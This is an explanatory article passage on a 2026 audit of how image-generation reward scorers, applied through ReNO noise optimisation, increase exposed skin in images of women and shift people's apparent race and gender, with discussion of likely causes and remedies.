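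Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. If three people each compared images for 400 prompts at each of ten checkpoints, they would make 12,000 judgments. At 10 seconds per judgment and $10 an hour, that would take about 33 hours of work in total and cost about $330.

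## A bias audit: what scorers do to pictures of people

A scorer can also favour one group of people over another. This is harder to notice than bent tennis rackets or over-saturated colours, because those faults make a picture look worse, whereas a picture of a White doctor is no worse than one of a Black doctor. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, a CVPR conference paper, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) pushed images along several scorers' gradients and measured how the people in them changed.

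### Changing only the noise

The audit relies on a method that Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, designed to improve single images without training the generator. ReNO keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise. It uses generators that make an image in one step, so the gradient only has to pass through the network once. If G(ε, p) is the image made from noise ε and prompt p, each update is

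ε ← ε + η·∇[K(ε) + λ·R(G(ε, p), p)]

where R is the scorer, λ its weight and η the step size. The term K keeps the noise at a typical length:

K(ε) = (d − 1)·ln‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

Here d is the number of values in the noise. K is highest when the noise has length √(d − 1), which is about 128 for SD-Turbo's 16,384 values. Random noise nearly always has about that length.

When a retrained generator makes a different picture, the cause could be the scorer, the other training prompts or the penalty for departing from the original model. ReNO keeps the prompt and the weights fixed, so a change in the picture is much easier to attribute to the scorer. But the scorer isn't the only influence. K controls only the length of the noise, so the noise can still take on patterns that random sampling would almost never produce. The generator also determines which pictures are easy to reach.

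ReNO normally makes 50 updates using PickScore, HPS v2.1, ImageReward and CLIP together, partly to avoid exploiting the flaws of any one scorer. In Eyring and colleagues' user study, SD-Turbo with ReNO beat plain SD-Turbo 77% of the time. Abdel Magid and colleagues instead made 100 updates with one scorer at a time. This probably changes the images more than ordinary ReNO does, but it isolates each scorer's effect.

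The audit tested PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, plain CLIP and the aesthetic predictor on SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD. It cites the HPS v2 paper without naming the exact version of HPS used. ReNO's software uses HPS v2.1, so the audit probably did too.

The audit also needed a control, because any push on the noise might change the person in the picture. The control reward depends only on how well the image would compress. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as the JPEG format does, and estimates how many fine-detail components in each block are too large to ignore. It involves no training data, and so no learned associations with people. (The main text describes the reward as increasing fine detail, while the formula in the supplement reduces it.)

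### Nudity and exposed skin

For the first experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues built 504 prompts by combining two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations, such as eating a pizza or standing next to a fire hydrant. Some prompts left out the group, the situation or both. None asked for nudity.

An automatic classifier rated each image as neutral, low, medium or high for unsafe content, and the audit counted everything except neutral as unsafe. A second program measured exposed skin as a share of the visible person:

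body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

PickScore had the largest effect on both measures. It raised the share of unsafe images by 19 percentage points on average for women and 7 for men. The audit calculates these figures by giving each image a 1 or a 0 before and after optimisation and averaging the differences. The largest increase for any pairing of scorer and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α DMD. On SD-Turbo, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor also raised the unsafe share more for women than for men.

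The classifier may itself treat women's bodies differently, as Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing each image with its own starting point removes only some of this bias. If the classifier flags a bare midriff on a woman but not on a man, the same change of clothing counts only for the woman. The skin measure doesn't depend on what the classifier flags, and it shows a similar gap, with PickScore increasing exposed skin 2.3 times as much for women as for men. So the gap is probably real, although "unsafe" here includes images that are only mildly revealing.

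### Apparent race and gender

The prompts in the second experiment covered 15 occupations without mentioning race, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". One-step generators rarely produce a varied set of people from such prompts. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore used CLIP to compare outputs with reference pictures and searched for starting noise that gave, for example, an Asian woman. They then ran ReNO from that noise.

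To label the people, Abdel Magid and colleagues took portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. They averaged the portraits' CLIP image vectors for each of eight combinations of race and gender, then gave each generated image the label of the closest average. The table uses their figures for 1,800 starting images and shows the percentage of each starting group whose label changed as described.

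| Reward | Black to White | Asian to White | Latino to White | Female to male | Male to female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 16.2 | 12.6 |
| ImageReward | 80.5 | 83.7 | 64.1 | 38.6 | 9.6 |
| CLIP | 32.8 | 40.1 | 35.9 | 25.8 | 13.4 |
| PickScore | 8.0 | 30.6 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7 | 15.6 | 38.5 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Control | 10.4 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 8.8 | 3.1 |

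HPS and ImageReward turned most non-White people White, far more often than the control did. PickScore, which had the largest effect on nudity, turned fewer Black people White than the control did. ImageReward also turned women into men four times as often as the reverse. The gender figures are harder to interpret because the prompt templates for eight of the 15 occupations include "his" or "her", as in "cooking in her kitchen".

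Relative to each score's usual range, ReNO weights ImageReward eight times as heavily as PickScore and four times as heavily as HPS. PickScore's low weight may partly explain its small effect on race. But HPS had a larger effect on race than ImageReward, even though HPS had a quarter of the weight, so the weights can't explain the whole pattern.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also reversed the objective so that ReNO lowered the score. If the scorer causes the shift, this should weaken the shift or change its direction, and it did. Raising the HPS score changed only 0.9% of White people to another group, while lowering it changed 30.7%. However, lowering the HPS score still turned 23.6% of Black people White, compared with 7.8% for the reversed control. Some of the original 86.1% therefore probably comes from the generators, which may default to generating White people whenever the noise changes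 a lot.

The race labels are fairly rough. There were only 78 Latino images, and a third of them became "White" even under the control. The labels also come from a CLIP model, and HPS and PickScore are CLIP models too, so optimisation could in principle move an image's CLIP vector without changing the person's appearance much. ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, makes this less likely to be the main explanation, and the sample images show visible changes. The team tried classifying skin tone instead, but the results depended too much on the lighting. They don't report having people check the race labels.

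A general measure of variety could miss this problem because images can differ more in layout and background while the people in them become more uniform. Eyring and colleagues compared images made from 50 different starting noises for each prompt and found that ReNO made them less alike. Their test used all four scorers together and different prompts, so the results don't conflict.

### Scores and employment statistics

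To find out whether the scores themselves favour certain groups, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of images in which mainly the person's race or gender varies. For each prompt, they fitted

score ≈ β₀ + β₁·race + β₂·gender + β₃·(race × gender)

The coefficient β₂ compares women and men under the same prompt, so the arbitrary offset that the Bradley–Terry loss allows for each prompt cancels.

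Gender mattered most when the prompt named an occupation. In a set of synthetic faces, occupations made up an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps. The gaps also correlated with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics, with faces tending to score higher when their gender matched that of most workers. But male faces also scored higher for many occupations where most workers are women, while the reverse didn't happen for occupations where most workers are men.

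The audit shows a link between scores and the share of women in each job. It doesn't compare scores with the racial make-up of the population or the workforce.

CLIP's original training may explain the link. CLIP's loss is lowest when the score for image x and caption c equals ln[p(x | c) / p(x)] plus a constant, where the probabilities describe the training data. For two pictures that differ only in gender, the ideal gap is then

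ln[p(woman | job) / p(man | job)] − ln[p(woman) / p(man)]

If 80% of the nurses in the training pictures are women, and women make up half of all the people pictured, a picture of a woman scores higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. Optimisation can then exaggerate the imbalance. A generator that copied the data would draw a male nurse one time in five, but one that always moved towards the higher score would hardly ever draw one. The audit doesn't test this explanation, which would account for the tilt towards men only if the training pictures show more men in those jobs than the labour statistics do.

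Race followed a different pattern. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". This fits the ReNO results, where optimizing for either scorer turned Asian people White more often than it did people of any other group. VQAScore, the probability of a "yes" answer that Lin and colleagues proposed as a score, ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

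### Where the preferences may come from

Abdel Magid and colleagues list the training images, the annotators' choices and the design of the scorer as possible causes, but they don't test them separately. In their comparison, plain CLIP turned 33% to 40% of each non-White group White even though it never learned from annotators, so the backbone probably contributes. HPS and PickScore share a backbone, but HPS's rates were far above plain CLIP's and PickScore's were below them. Apart from the difference in weights, the most obvious explanation is that they learned from different people's choices among different images.

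The images in Pick-a-Pic may explain PickScore's effect on nudity. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examined the images that users had chosen in ten random samples of 1,000 examples. Some showed naked or sexualised women even though the prompt, such as "An asian woman", didn't ask for this. A keyword filter on the prompts couldn't catch these images. The samples also contained child sexual abuse material, and the dataset's creators took Pick-a-Pic offline when they learned of this.

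This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because a scorer learns little about nudity from a pair in which both women are naked. To show that users' choices caused PickScore's preference, one would have to check whether users chose the more revealing image more often than not.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared preferences within pairs that had a man in one image and a woman in the other, grouped by activity. In HPD v2, annotators favoured the man for 18 of 26 activities, and in Pick-a-Pic, users favoured the woman for 11 of 18. If people had no preference, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPD v2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic, so neither result alone is strong evidence of a gender preference. White people accounted for 43% of the ethnic preferences in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but these shares may mostly reflect how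 often the generators drew white people.

If the audit did use HPS v2.1, the evidence has another gap. According to Cai and colleagues, that version was trained on a dataset its developers haven't released, so outsiders can't check what its annotators saw or chose.

### Retrained generators and possible remedies

The audit doesn't retrain a generator, but Cai and colleagues compared two video generators with versions that other teams had trained on preference scorers. For prompts that named a person's ethnicity but not their gender, the share of men rose from 74% to 76% in a generator trained on HPS v2.0, and from 88% to 92% in one trained on HPS v2.1 and two other models. For prompts that named neither, the chance that two videos showed people of different ethnic groups fell from 5.4% to 2.7% in the first generator and from 12.5% to 11.2% in the second. These shifts are much smaller than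 those in the audit, perhaps because the original generators already drew mostly White people and had little room to change.

Cai and colleagues labelled the videos with three VLMs and compared the labels for 400 videos with human labels. The correlation was 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, which is another reason to be more cautious about automatic race labels than gender labels.

They also tried to correct the bias by training scorers on preference data with a deliberately chosen demographic mix, and they report that this can steer who appears in the videos. This gives developers some control, but a scorer with the opposite bias could push the generator too far the other way.

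Eyring and colleagues suggest adding safety and fairness objectives to ReNO's reward. A penalty for nudity fits this approach easily, because a program can detect nudity in a single image. Fair representation is harder, because a scorer rates one image at a time, and the balance of race and gender among pictures of doctors, for example, can only be measured across many images. A developer could instead penalise any change in the person's apparent race or gender during optimisation, although this would build an unreliable classifier into the reward.

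Subtracting the scores for two wordings of a prompt, as SRPO does, might also reduce this bias. HPS and ImageReward rank White people highest for both flattering and unflattering descriptions. Much of their racial preference therefore doesn't seem to depend on the wording and should cancel out. The audit calls for better data and training methods but doesn't test any remedy.
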